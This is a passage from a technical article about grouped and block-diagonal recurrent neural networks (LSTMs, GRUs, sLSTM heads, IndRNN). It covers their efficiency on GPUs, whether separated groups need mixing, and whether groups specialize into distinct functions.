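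Two public descriptions of the code don't settle whether the projection is divided among the groups, and the parameter counts are better evidence. The notes to *F-LM* list one setting for the number of groups and another for the size of the projection, without explaining how the two interact. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, adopted the design as GLSTMCell, and its documentation describes the cell as one smaller LSTM per group. With 128 units, 4 groups and a 200-number input, each small LSTM has 32 units and reads 50 of the numbers. This fits a fully divided layer, but the documentation's only rule about the projection is that its size must be divisible by the number of groups. An undivided projection would need the same rule, because the cell must split the projected state into equal slices at the next step.

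### Heads and fast memory

Block-diagonal LSTMs returned in 2024 with the sLSTM. Its heads save parameters, as groups did in 2017, but they are one part of a larger redesign. The sLSTM's input gate can be exponential, so a new item can outweigh everything already in memory, and a running total of the gate values keeps the output in range. *xLSTM* calls the combination of this gating with heads a new form of "memory mixing", its term for the recurrent connections between cells.

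Recurrent connections are worth keeping, with fewer weights, because they let a network do things that faster designs cannot. One test in *xLSTM* is parity, in which a model reads a string made from two kinds of symbol and reports whether one of them occurred an even number of times. The models were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on longer ones, up to 256. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a network of sLSTM blocks scored 1.0 and a transformer 0.03. The mLSTM, a companion cell that stores a matrix instead of single numbers and has no recurrent weights between hidden states, scored 0.04. This supports having recurrent weights but doesn't show whether they should cross between heads, because parity needs only one bit of memory and a single head could solve it while the others did nothing.

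A recurrent network has to process a sequence one step at a time. In *FlashRNN*, Pöppel and colleagues tried to make each step as fast as possible, and the layout of a GPU explains why blocks help. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, which it can read at up to 3 terabytes per second, and 132 processing units. Each unit has 256 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is about ten times as fast as main memory, and 256 kilobytes of registers, which are faster still. A simple program fetches the recurrent weights from main memory at every time step, although they do not change during a sequence. FlashRNN's "fused" kernel (a kernel is a program that runs on the GPU) loads the weights into registers once and keeps them there for the whole sequence, using on-chip memory for any overflow. Its "alternating" kernel reloads them at every step.

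An LSTM layer with 768 units has 2,359,296 recurrent weights, which take up 4.7 megabytes at two bytes each. They would fill the registers of 18 processing units, which would have to share results at every step. If the layer is split into 12 heads of 64 units, each head has 16,384 weights, or about 33 kilobytes, and fits easily in one processing unit. A second version of the code, written in the GPU language Triton, runs each head as a separate program, which keeps its own block in on-chip memory and runs without waiting for the others. That version was about twice as fast as the fused kernel for heads of 16 and 32 units, but it could not train heads larger than 64 units.

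Pöppel and colleagues then tested how the number of heads affects accuracy. They took a 12-block transformer language model, replaced its attention layers with LSTM or sLSTM layers, and trained each version on 15 billion tokens of text using eight H100s. The versions with one head had 190 million parameters and those with 12 heads had 164 million. The whole difference comes from the recurrent matrices, because using 12 heads removes eleven twelfths of the recurrent weights, or 26 million.

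| Layer and kernel | Perplexity, 1 head | Perplexity, 12 heads | Hours, 1 head | Hours, 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fused | 22.1 | 22.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| LSTM, alternating | 21.9 | 22.1 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| sLSTM, fused | 21.3 | 21.7 | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| sLSTM, alternating | 21.4 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 9.7 |

The LSTM's loss of accuracy is too small to be meaningful, since changing the kernel, which should not affect accuracy, moved the one-head result by 0.2 points. The sLSTM lost 0.4 points with either kernel. That looks more like a real loss, but it is still under 2%, whereas Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's four groups raised perplexity by 16%.

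The two experiments differ in many ways, but it probably matters a lot that Kuchaiev and Ginsburg split the input weights as well as the recurrent ones. FlashRNN splits only the recurrent weights into heads, and the transformer-style blocks around the heads contain other layers that can combine their outputs. FlashRNN's comparison is also stricter, because every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the grouped ones couldn't catch up by training for more steps.

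With the fused kernel, 12 heads cut the LSTM's training time by 40%. With the alternating kernel, they cut it by 11%, although the reduction in arithmetic is the same. Most of the gain therefore depends on blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory beside the processor. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg counted parameters, but for Pöppel and colleagues, the size of each block relative to this memory matters more.

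Grouping was still not the fastest option in the comparison. PyTorch's built-in LSTM, which supports only one head, finished in 4.5 hours. Its perplexity was worse, at 25.8, and Pöppel and colleagues could not explain why, since a single call to either implementation gives almost the same numbers. The original transformer took 2.9 hours and reached a perplexity of 17.9. Heads reduce the computation a recurrent layer needs, but in this comparison they did not make it competitive with the transformer as a language model.

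### Where the design survives

The largest xLSTM language model does not use block-diagonal recurrence. In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, using an architecture that "fully relies on mLSTM cells". Each layer has eight heads but no recurrent weight matrix to divide into blocks. The researchers chose the mLSTM because it can process a whole training sequence in parallel. Earlier results suggested that this choice would do little harm to language modelling. When Pöppel and colleagues compared models of about 400 million parameters in *xLSTM*, the one with only mLSTM blocks had a perplexity of 13.43, and the one with an sLSTM in every eighth block had 13.48.

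Small blocks can also waste time. The earlier mLSTM computed some of its internal vectors using block-diagonal matrices with 4-by-4 blocks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Beck and colleagues replaced them with full matrices, because many tiny operations leave a GPU's matrix hardware partly idle. Together with other architectural changes, this made training 3.5 times faster for a model of 1.4 billion parameters, with slightly worse perplexity. A block-diagonal matrix always has fewer weights than a full one of the same size, but whether it also runs faster depends on the size of its blocks and on the program that multiplies them.

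The sLSTM is still useful in smaller models. The public xLSTM code from Pöppel and colleagues keeps it for the original architecture, which is separate from the one used for the 7-billion-parameter model. The example configuration has seven blocks, including one sLSTM block with four heads, and the instructions refer users who want more speed to FlashRNN.

Outside language modelling, the best-known case is DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent by Hafner and colleagues that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined sequences of events. It keeps track of the changing scene with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Later versions divide the GRU's recurrent weights into eight blocks so that its memory can grow without parameters and computation growing quadratically. This is the same argument that Kuchaiev and Ginsburg made.

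ESPnet, an open-source speech-processing toolkit, still includes the older form of grouped LSTM, a layer that by default divides 1,024 hidden units into two LSTMs of 512. A setting that is off by default rearranges the units after each grouped layer. The rearrangement comes from Gao and colleagues, who accepted that grouping saves parameters and computation but thought that strictly separate groups would lose information the network needs.

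## Separation as a loss that mixing should repair

Gao and colleagues expected strict grouping to cause a "significant drop of representation power", because it cuts off correlations between features. Stacking more grouped layers does not help, since each group's top layer still depends only on that group's slice of the input.

Strict grouping prevents gates from combining features across groups. "Correlation" is a loose word for this loss, because the groups' states may already be statistically correlated. Suppose that one group in a language model tracks whether the subject is plural, and another tracks whether a subordinate clause is still open. A memory cell that should switch on only when the subject is plural and the clause has closed needs a gate that reads both groups, which a strictly grouped stack doesn't have. The output layer can add up evidence from the two groups, but no cell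 can store the combination unless one group learns to track both facts itself. A repair has to bring features from both groups into the same gates.

### Rearranging the units

The obvious repair is a dense projection after each grouped layer, which would let every unit affect every other but add $N^2$ weights. Gao and colleagues rejected it because it would add too many weights. For a plain recurrent network with two groups and inputs as wide as the hidden state, they were clearly right: grouping reduces the layer from $2N^2$ weights to $N^2$, and the projection would add the other $N^2$ back. Their objection is weaker for an LSTM with two groups, where grouping removes $4N^2$ weights and the projection would add back only a quarter of that. With 16 groups, however, the LSTM layer has $N^2/2$ weights, so the projection would be twice as large as the layer itself.

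They used a fixed permutation instead, which they took from ShuffleNet, an image network. This representation rearrangement has no parameters and added almost nothing to the running time. For $N = 8$ units in $K = 2$ groups, it works as follows:

1. Reshape the hidden state into a table with $K$ rows and $N/K$ columns, so that each row holds one group.
2. Transpose the table, so that each column holds one group.
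3. Flatten the table back into a vector, row by row.

$$(1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8) \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}1&2&3&4\\5&6&7&8\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}1&5\\2&6\\3&7\\4&8\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; (1,5,2,6,3,7,4,8)$$

The next grouped operation splits this vector in half. Its first group receives units 1, 5, 2 and 6, and its second receives 3, 7, 4 and 8, so each new group holds half of each old one. In general, every new group receives $N/K^2$ units from every old group, if that is a whole number. A layer with 256 units and 16 groups is at the limit, since each new group gets exactly one unit from each old group. With 32 groups of 8 units, a new group could take units from only 8 of the 32 old ones.

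Gao and colleagues apply the permutation in two places, with very different consequences. Between layers, it changes which features the next layer's groups read but leaves every recurrent matrix block-diagonal. Between time steps, it changes the recurrence itself. If $\Pi$ is the matrix that performs the permutation, the gates now receive $R\,\Pi\,h_{t-1}$ where they used to receive $R\,h_{t-1}$. In the example, the effective recurrent matrix is

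$$R\,\Pi = \begin{pmatrix} A & 0 & B & 0 \\ 0 & C & 0 & D \end{pmatrix}$$

where each letter stands for a block of weights with four rows and two columns. $A$ and $B$ together contain the columns of the old block $R^1$, and $C$ and $D$ contain those of $R^2$. Half of the 64 entries are still zero, so the layer costs no more than before, but the nonzero entries no longer lie in square blocks along the diagonal.

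With this rearrangement, units 1, 2, 5 and 6 feed units 1 to 4, and units 3, 4, 7 and 8 feed units 5 to 8. Unit 5 can now affect units 1 to 4 one step later, which it could not do in the strictly grouped layer. Every unit reaches four units after one step and all eight after two, so renumbering the units cannot restore the blocks. The layer no longer has groups of units that feed only one another, and "two groups" now describes how the computer stores and multiplies the weights.

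### How much accuracy the rearranged network keeps

On Penn Treebank, a small language-modelling dataset with 929,000 training words, Gao and colleagues used two LSTM layers of 1,500 units. An ungrouped network of this size has 36 million LSTM weights and 30 million word-vector parameters. Using two groups halves the number of LSTM weights but doesn't change the number of word-vector parameters, so the published total falls from 66 million to 48 million. Gao and colleagues also tried two established improvements: Bayesian dropout, which switches units off at random during training to prevent overfitting, and word tying, which uses the same word vectors at the input and the output.

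| Network | Parameters, ungrouped | Test perplexity, ungrouped | Parameters, 2 groups | Test perplexity, 2 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 66M | 78.4 | 48M | 78.6 |
| With Bayesian dropout | 66M | 75.2 | 48M | 75.8 |
| With word tying | 51M | 74.3 | 33M | 73.3 |
| With both | 51M | 73.2 | 33M | 71.8 |

The grouped network is slightly worse in two rows and better in the other two. The ungrouped figures come from earlier papers by other teams, so a difference of about a point in either direction could come from training details. Using two rearranged groups appears to have reduced performance little or not at all here.

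The tests with more groups used translation and summarization. For German-to-English translation, the network trained on about 153,000 sentence pairs from the IWSLT 2014 evaluation campaign. For summarization, it learned to write headlines from 3.8 million news articles. BLEU and ROUGE-1 both measure overlap with human-written text, and higher is better. The parameter counts cover only the recurrent layers.

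| Groups | Parameters, translation | BLEU | Parameters, summarization | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0M | 31.03 | 24.1M | 34.4 |
| 2 | 4.3M | 31.08 | 17.0M | 34.8 |
| 4 | 3.4M | 30.96 | 13.5M | 34.3 |
| 8 | 3.0M | 30.73 | 11.8M | 34.3 |
| 16 | 2.7M | 30.35 | 10.9M | 33.8 |

Using 16 groups lowered BLEU by only 0.68 points and ROUGE-1 by 0.6, which is surprisingly little. But the parameter counts show that much of each network was never grouped. If all the recurrent layers were grouped, 16 groups would leave a sixteenth of the weights, whereas here nearly half remain. The counts fit a fixed part of roughly 2.6 million parameters for translation and 10 million for summarization, plus a part that shrinks as the number of groups grows. Gao and colleagues left the decoder's first layer, which computes attention over the source text, as an ordinary LSTM because this was easier to implement,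 and that probably accounts for much of the fixed part. It also means that features from all the groups could mix in a full LSTM layer, so the small decline isn't a clean measure of the loss from separating layers into 16 groups.

They also trained larger networks to translate from English to German on 4.5 million sentence pairs from WMT'14. The network with two groups scored 23.93 BLEU with 111 million recurrent parameters, and the one with four groups scored 23.61 with 78 million. Google's GNMT system had scored 24.61 with, by their estimate, about 160 million. They didn't include an ungrouped version of their own network in the comparison, so the 0.7-point gap between GNMT and the two-group network could come from any difference between the two systems.

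### The ablation

None of those results shows that rearrangement was what preserved the accuracy. For that, Gao and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. They trained the Penn Treebank network with and without rearrangement and measured perplexity:

| Groups | Without rearrangement | With rearrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.5 | 78.6 |
| 4 | 86.6 | 82.6 |

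The ungrouped network scores 78.4. Two strictly separate groups score 4.1 points lower, and rearrangement recovers all but 0.2 points of that loss. This is good evidence that cutting the connections hurt performance and that a permutation without parameters could repair the damage.

Rearrangement recovers a smaller share of the loss with four groups. Strict separation worsens the result by 8.2 points, and rearrangement recovers only 4.0 of them, which brings the network level with two groups that never mix. Going from two groups to four worsens the result by about four points whether or not the units are rearranged, so much of the loss seems to come from something other than isolation. The most likely cause is the number of weights, since the LSTM layers have 9 million with four groups and 18 million with two. A fixed permutation may also mix four groups poorly, because each gate can still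 read only a quarter of the units at a time. Testing a four-group network widened to have as many weights as the two-group one would help separate these explanations. Gao and colleagues point out that grouping makes such wider networks practical, but they did not include one in the ablation.

The ablation also removes rearrangement between layers and between time steps together. The networks in the left column have neither, and those in the right column have both. Two more networks, each with only one kind, would have shown which kind matters. If mixing between layers is enough, a designer can keep the groups separate inside each layer and lose little. But if the gain comes from mixing between time steps, good accuracy depends on giving up the block-diagonal recurrence. Gao and colleagues report one perplexity per network and say that other tasks gave similar results, without giving the figures.

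### Whether the G-LSTM had the problem

Gao and colleagues knew of only one earlier recurrent network with groups, the G-LSTM. They wrote that it assumed independent features and therefore failed to capture correlations between groups. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg do state that assumption, but the failure does not follow for the networks they trained, because the projection $P$, which was apparently undivided, already mixed the groups between time steps and between layers.

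Rearrangement would have added nothing to such a network. The gates would receive $R\,\Pi\,P\,(o_t \odot \tanh(c_t))$, and $\Pi P$ is just $P$ with its rows reordered, a matrix that training could have found directly. The undivided $P$ can do whatever the permutation does and much more, but it needs the extra weights that Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The criticism does apply to the G-LSTM if it works as its equations and its description of "independent" groups suggest, and to any version with a divided projection. Gao and colleagues did not train a G-LSTM for comparison, and the two papers' perplexities cannot be compared because they come from different datasets. But the four-group G-LSTM did much worse than its baseline despite the mixing, which is another sign that isolation is not the only thing that can hurt a grouped network.

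### Grouped recurrence in speech enhancement

Engineers working on speech enhancement, the removal of background noise from recorded speech, adopted the design early. Their networks often have to run in real time on a phone or hearing aid, so recurrent layers that need little computation are valuable.

In *Learning Complex Spectral Mapping With Gated Convolutional Recurrent Networks* (2019), Tan and Wang put two grouped LSTM layers between a convolutional encoder and decoder. They trained the network on about 500 hours of noisy speech and tested it on babble and cafeteria noise. Versions with 1, 2, 4 and 8 groups had similar scores on STOI, which estimates how intelligible speech is, and PESQ, which estimates how good it sounds. Tan and Wang describe the rearrangement of features across groups as a layer between successive recurrent layers, with no permutation between time steps. If they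 implemented it that way, each recurrent matrix stayed block-diagonal, and eight groups that exchanged no information within a layer did about as well as one undivided layer. This suggests that mixing between time steps can be unnecessary, at least when convolutional layers on either side also combine features. *DBNet* (2021) uses the same arrangement, with two LSTMs in each of two layers.

Other researchers left out the permutation. In *Towards efficient models for real-time deep noise suppression*, Braun, Gamper and colleagues (2021) studied networks with a single recurrent GRU layer. They found that sound quality improved with the layer's width, but the computation it required grew with the square of the width, so they divided the layer into disconnected parallel GRUs. Going from one GRU to four reduced the computation "with very little performance loss", as measured by a neural network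 that predicts listeners' ratings. *Efficient Acoustic Echo Suppression with Condition-Aware Training* (2023) uses ten parallel GRUs.

This contrasts with the Penn Treebank ablation, where strict separation hurt performance substantially. One difference is that Braun and colleagues' network has no second recurrent layer that the separation could affect, and its convolutional decoder can combine the groups' outputs at every time step. Removing noise may also require fewer combinations of distant features than predicting words does. Braun and colleagues did not train a version with rearrangement, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have recovered the small loss.

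Schröter, Escalante-B. and colleagues (2021), in *DeepFilterNet*, divided both linear and GRU layers into eight groups of 64 units and shuffled the outputs "to recover inter-group correlations". Schröter, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *DeepFilterNet2*, replaced the grouped GRUs with one ordinary GRU of 256 units. They had implemented the groups as separate small layers, which added a lot of overhead. Gao and colleagues had warned about this problem in 2018 and avoided it by batching all the groups' multiplications into one operation. The simplified network took 0.04 seconds to process a second of sound on a laptop, down from 0.11. It had more parameters (2.31 million, up from 1.78 million) and a slightly better PESQ score (3.08, up from 3.04). *DeepFilterNet2* also changed the encoder and the convolutions, so ungrouping the GRUs can explain only part of the improvement.

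In *GTCRN* (2024), Rong, Sun and colleagues presented a much smaller network, with 23,700 parameters by their original count. It also has grouped recurrent layers, but the developers dropped the explicit shuffle. They wrote in their notes, available in biglinux's *GTCRN*, a public copy of the code, that the shuffle can prevent the model from processing sound as a live stream, but they didn't explain why. Shuffling within one time step needs no future input, so the problem probably lies in how the code applied the shuffle. The fully connected layer after each grouped layer now has to do the mixing. Gao and colleagues had ruled out this kind of learned, dense mixing because it required too many resources, but it requires few in such a small network.

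Later networks have kept the grouped recurrence while changing most of the parts around it. *UL-UNAS* (Rong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps it and redesigns the convolutional layers with an automated search. On the same test recordings, PESQ rose from 2.87 to 3.09 with nearly the same amount of computation. *A Lightweight Hybrid Dual Channel Speech Enhancement System under Low-SNR Conditions* (2025) also keeps the grouped recurrence and extends the design to two-channel audio. *Fast-ULCNet* (2026) instead replaces the GRUs in an existing network with recurrent cells that need less computation, which cuts the parameters by more than half and the delay by 34% on average.

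*Real-time multichannel deep speech enhancement in hearing aids* (2024) describes a network whose groups share one set of weights and exchange information through "group communication" modules. Because the groups apply the same operation to different features, any specialization would have to come from the data each group receives.

None of this work tests the mixing step. Tan and Wang varied the number of groups but always kept the mixing. The ablation in *GTCRN* covers two other components, one that gathers neighbouring frequencies and one that computes attention. Schröter and colleagues give no result without mixing. For speech, the belief that groups need mixing therefore rests mainly on the argument and the four perplexities from 2018.

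### Small-world wiring

A few months before that paper, Gray, Radford and Kingma released fast code for matrices made mostly of zero blocks in OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* (covered in December 2017 by The Register's *OpenAI uses cunning code to speed up GPU machine learning*). The nonzero blocks can lie anywhere, not just along the diagonal, so a designer can remove most of the weights without dividing the units into groups.

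They used this freedom to build LSTMs with small-world wiring, in which most pairs of units have no direct connection but a short chain of connections joins any two. They wanted information to spread quickly through a very sparse network. The rearranged layer of Gao and colleagues has the same property, with more regular wiring. In the eight-unit example, any unit can reach all the others within two steps.

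The largest of these LSTMs had almost 20,000 hidden units, about five times as many as a dense network with a similar number of parameters. Full recurrent connections at that width would need 25 times as many weights, so the sparse network can have kept only about one possible connection in 25. A block-diagonal matrix that sparse would have about 25 isolated groups. At roughly 100 million parameters, the sparse network's error in predicting text was 1.048 bits per character, compared with 1.059 for the dense network. It also beat the dense network on every sentiment dataset tested, and it misclassified 5.01% of the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, compared with the previous record of 5.91%.

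These gains show that an LSTM can do better with more units and fewer connections per unit. But the small-world pattern may not be the cause, because the sparse networks were also much wider than the dense ones. A comparison with a block-diagonal network of the same width and sparsity would measure how much the links between groups help, but OpenAI doesn't report one. Kingma told The Register at the time that the team did not yet have a definitive view of when and where the new code helped.

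## Separate groups as candidates for distinct functions

Links between groups help information spread, but they also make it harder to see each group as a unit with its own function. Some researchers value separation because they expect groups that cannot exchange information to learn different functions, which would let a person understand a network one group at a time. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg offered only a guess about levels of abstraction, but the best-known evidence for this idea comes from AlexNet, the image classifier that inspired their design.

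### AlexNet's color filters

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, split evenly between two graphics cards. Each filter is a pattern of weights that the network applies to patches of 11 by 11 pixels across the image. Krizhevsky and colleagues plotted the trained filters and found that those on one card largely ignored color, while those on the other mostly responded to particular colors. The training objective did not require this difference. Both cards received the same full-color image, the filters were all the same size, and the starting weights all came from the same random distribution. The one restriction was that a first-layer filter could feed only the second-layer filters on its own card.

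Krizhevsky and colleagues saw the split in every run, whatever the starting weights, although the color filters could form on either card. They published one picture of the filters but gave no measure of how complete the split was and did not report the number of runs. Readers can at least check the split easily by eye, because a first-layer filter has separate red, green and blue weights for every pixel.

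AlexNet is a fair comparison for a grouped LSTM in which every group reads the whole input, since neither network gives its groups different input. The LSTM's groups might specialize more sharply, because a strictly grouped LSTM layer keeps them separate at every time step, whereas AlexNet's third layer reads from both GPUs. But color is an unusually easy way to divide an image, and it isn't obvious that text can be divided as naturally.

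### Branches in later image networks

Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, looked for the same effect elsewhere. They define a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to what parallel layers are computing. They sorted neurons into families using feature visualization, which produces images that strongly activate a given neuron, and then checked which branch each family was in. Their clearest counts come from two neighboring layers of InceptionV1, a classifier whose layers mostly split into four branches. In each layer, every neuron in the family they counted was in the smallest branch, which uses 5-by-5 filters.

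| Layer | Family of neurons | Found in the 5-by-5 branch | Size of that branch | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | Black-and-white versus color | 9 of 9 | 32 of 256 neurons | Less than 1 in $10^8$ |
| mixed3b | Curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes | 30 of 30 | 96 of 480 neurons | Less than 1 in $10^{20}$ |

The first probability follows from the branch's size. The branch holds an eighth of the layer, so nine neurons placed at random would all land in it about once in $8^9$, or 134 million, tries. Voss and colleagues presumably chose these families after looking at the neurons, which makes the probabilities weaker evidence than if they had predicted the families beforehand. But choosing the families afterwards can't explain probabilities this small.

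With chance ruled out, filter size could still explain the specialization. The 5-by-5 branch has larger filters than its neighbors, and larger filters may simply suit curves. Voss and colleagues acknowledge this problem but respond that the two layers contain fairly similar features at the same scale, yet the 5-by-5 branch has no curves in one layer and no color detectors in the other. Bozoukov (2025) later studied five deeper layers of the same network with sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into features that are easier to interpret. The 5-by-5 branches were specialized there too, as was one 1-by-1 branch, and similar features tended to appear in branches with the same filter size from layer to layer. This consistency makes the specialization look more dependable, but it also makes filter size a more likely cause. The groups of an LSTM normally have the same size and form,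 so these results are weaker evidence about them than the AlexNet results are.

Branches that start out alike are the better comparison. When Voss and colleagues retrained AlexNet, the color split reappeared. It also appeared in other architectures whose first few layers they divided in two, and in networks trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs. In a network with four first-layer branches, one detected high-frequency black-and-white patterns, one detected mid-frequency patterns that were mostly black and white, and the other two detected mid-frequency and low-frequency color. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) also covers branches with identical architectures, and reports that image-generating networks separated pictures of animals into channels for features such as fur.

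AlexNet's later layers are also split between the two cards, but Voss and colleagues found no overall division of function there. They saw dozens of small clusters of neurons, each on one card or the other, but were not confident that these were more than patterns in noise. Clear specialization in later layers tended to occur when a branch was a small part of its layer. A recurrent layer with many heads is therefore a more promising place to look for specialization than one with two groups.

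This evidence concerns where features are. It doesn't establish what each branch contributes to the classifier's decisions. Establishing that would require removing or altering a branch and observing which decisions change.

### Why related features might gather in one group

Voss and colleagues' intuition is that the cause is a feedback loop during training. The early part of a branch improves the network most by forming features that the later part can use, and the later part does best by using features the early part already forms, so related features accumulate in the same branch. A grouped LSTM could have the same loop through time, because a hidden unit's recurrent weights connect only to gates in its own group. If one group has begun to track whether a quotation is open, a unit that detects quotation marks is more useful to the recurrence in that group than in any other.

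They also suggest that branches may put fixed borders around clusters that would form even in an unbranched network. They took an InceptionV1 with unbranched first and second layers and analyzed the absolute values of the weights between them with singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a matrix. The strongest pattern in the connections separated color from black and white, and the second seemed to correspond to frequency. They therefore predicted that a network with four branches would divide by frequency as well as color, and it did. One could test this idea for LSTMs by looking for clusters in the recurrent matrix of an ungrouped network. If there are none, or if they are much larger than the planned groups, there is less reason to expect the group borders to separate distinct functions.

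A feedback loop can amplify an accidental difference between branches. Suppose that branches A and B each pass on a color signal through three weights in a row, and that the target for the sum of their contributions is 1. A's weights all start at 0.2 and B's at 0.1, so A contributes $0.2^3 = 0.008$ and B contributes 0.001. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the product of the other two in its branch, so the stronger branch grows much faster. With small training steps, by the time the sum reaches 1, A contributes about 0.995 and B about 0.005. If the starting weights are swapped, so are the final contributions. If both branches start at 0.1, they get the same updates and each ends up contributing half.

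The same reasoning applies to groups of any size, provided they have the same design and the same access to the input. Swapping all the weights of groups A and B, along with the weights connecting them to later layers, leaves the network's output unchanged. Training from the swapped weights produces the same result with the groups swapped. The architecture therefore can't determine which group gets which job. Any division of labor must come from the random starting weights or another random element that treats the groups differently, such as dropout inside them. If the starting weights of both groups come from the same distribution, each group is equally likely to end up with the color filters. That is why Krizhevsky and colleagues had to add that their result held only up to a renumbering of the cards.

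A claim about one group, such as "head 3 handles negation," may be true of one trained model and false of the next, even if the two have the same design and training data. Averaging head 3's behavior over many runs would hide any specialization, because if every run divides the work perfectly but at random, all the heads have the same average. Researchers have to match heads by what they do before comparing runs, and with eight heads there are 40,320 possible matchings between two runs.

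InceptionV1's branches avoid this problem because they differ in size and filters, so the same branch can specialize in the same way each time the network is trained. A G-LSTM language model still has the problem because its groups are interchangeable before training, and so are the slices of the word vector they receive.

The symmetry between groups also doesn't imply that they will specialize at all. In the calculation above, a second signal, such as shape, would have its own random starting weights, and A would be as likely as B to end up carrying it. A could therefore carry both signals while B does almost nothing. Something has to prevent this, and limited capacity is the obvious candidate, because 48 filters may be too few to cover both color and fine detail well. But a group of several hundred LSTM cells may have enough capacity for many functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural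 modules under resource constraints* reports from controlled tests that only extreme structural modularity guarantees specialization.

### Memory groups for body parts

If the parts of the input have fixed meanings, a designer can assign jobs to groups directly. *NTU RGB+D* (Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues, 2016) did this to recognize human actions. Its dataset contains 56,880 recordings of 40 people performing 60 actions, such as drinking or falling down, with the three-dimensional positions of 25 joints. The paper divided an LSTM's memory cells into five groups, one for the torso and one for each arm and leg. Each group reads only the joints of its body part.

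The part-aware LSTM looks like a grouped LSTM with a meaningful input, but its equations describe something different. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out biases, the input gate of part $p$ is

$$i_t^p = \sigma(W_i^p x_t^p + R_i^p h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t^p$ contains only that part's joints but $h_{t-1}$ is the whole hidden state. The forget gate and cell input have the same form, and all five parts share an output gate that reads everything. The left-arm cells can therefore respond to the right leg one step later. This is the reverse of an sLSTM with full input weights, where only the recurrence is separate.

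The part-aware network was somewhat more accurate than an ordinary LSTM. With two layers each, the part-aware network recognized 62.9% of actions by people not seen in training, and the ordinary LSTM recognized 60.7%. For actions filmed from an unfamiliar camera angle, the figures were 70.3% and 67.3%. Shahroudy and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization. They argue that joints within a body part move together, so the network can do without many of the links between parts, and dropping those links reduces overfitting. They did not compare it with a network that assigned joints to five groups at random, so it is unclear whether the anatomical grouping matters or only the smaller number of weights.

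They also tested an earlier design, HBRNN-L, whose first layer has a separate recurrent subnetwork for each body part and whose later layers gradually combine them. It scored 59.1% and 64.0%, below the ordinary two-layer LSTM. HBRNN-L differs from the part-aware network in many ways, but its result gives no reason to think stricter separation would have helped.

Shahroudy and colleagues did not examine what the cells for each body part stored. It's reasonable to call the left-arm group specialized in one sense, since its direct input comes only from the left arm. But that specialization comes from the input wiring and would exist before training, so we can infer little from it about a grouped LSTM whose groups all receive the same words.

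### Units that a researcher can study alone

Even without distinct jobs, separate units might be easier to analyze. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, make this argument for the most extreme form of grouping, in which every group has one unit. Their network has no gates, and its update is

$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + u \odot h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is usually the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $u$ is a vector, so each unit has only one recurrent weight, which connects it to itself. Li and colleagues point out that in an ordinary recurrent network every unit's past affects every other unit, which makes it hard to understand what one unit does without considering the rest. In an IndRNN layer, a unit's activity depends only on the layer's input and the unit's own past activity.

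Li and colleagues supported the claim with an experiment on the adding problem, in which a network reads a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, two of them flagged, and must output the sum of those two. They trained a network with two layers of 128 units and recorded its activity on a sequence of 5,000 steps. First-layer units responded strongly at the flagged positions. In the second layer, one unit accumulated the numbers into a long-term memory, while the others mostly held their own state or kept short-term information not needed for the answer.

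Li and colleagues then tested whether that one unit was enough. They kept the trained first layer, reduced the second layer to the accumulating unit with its trained weights, and retrained only the output, which now had one weight and one bias. The small network still solved the problem at 5,000 steps. This is stronger evidence than a picture of activity, because it shows that a single identified unit can do the second layer's job. The other 127 units might also be able to do it, and testing that would have required removing the accumulating unit and keeping the rest. The task is also about as favorable to this result as possible, because it needs only one running total.

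The experiment was possible because removing the other second-layer units doesn't change the remaining one. Groups in a strictly grouped LSTM layer have the same property. If group B is removed, group A still goes through the same states for the same input. In an ordinary LSTM, removing some units disturbs the others at the next step, so a loss of accuracy may come from the missing units or from the disruption. I think this independence is the best reason to treat groups as natural units for interpretation, even if they haven't specialized. But the groups must actually be separate. With an undivided projection or a permutation between time steps, removing B also changes A.

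Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, add that you can tell how long a unit remembers from its recurrent weight $u$. While a rectifier unit stays active, a change in its state is multiplied by $u$ at every step. After 100 steps, 37% of the change remains if $u = 0.99$, but only 0.003% if $u = 0.9$. You can't tell how long an LSTM group remembers in this way, because its forget gates change with the input and its units still affect one another.

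Separating units within a layer also doesn't make their activity meaningful. Each IndRNN unit takes a weighted sum of the entire input, and each unit in the next layer receives input from every unit in the layer below, so a unit can be isolated from its neighbors and still respond to many unrelated things. In larger groups, the units within a group also still interact with one another, so a researcher who isolates a head of 64 LSTM cells still has to explain a 64-cell LSTM.

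### Modules that compete for the input

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, start from an argument that favors block-diagonal recurrence. Suppose a sequence comes from $k$ processes that do not affect one another. A recurrent network can give each process its own equal share of the hidden state only if a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of its recurrent connections is exactly zero. With six processes, that fraction is five sixths. Ordinary training rarely sets so many weights to exactly zero, but a designer can do it in advance by dividing the hidden state into six equal groups with no recurrent connections between them.

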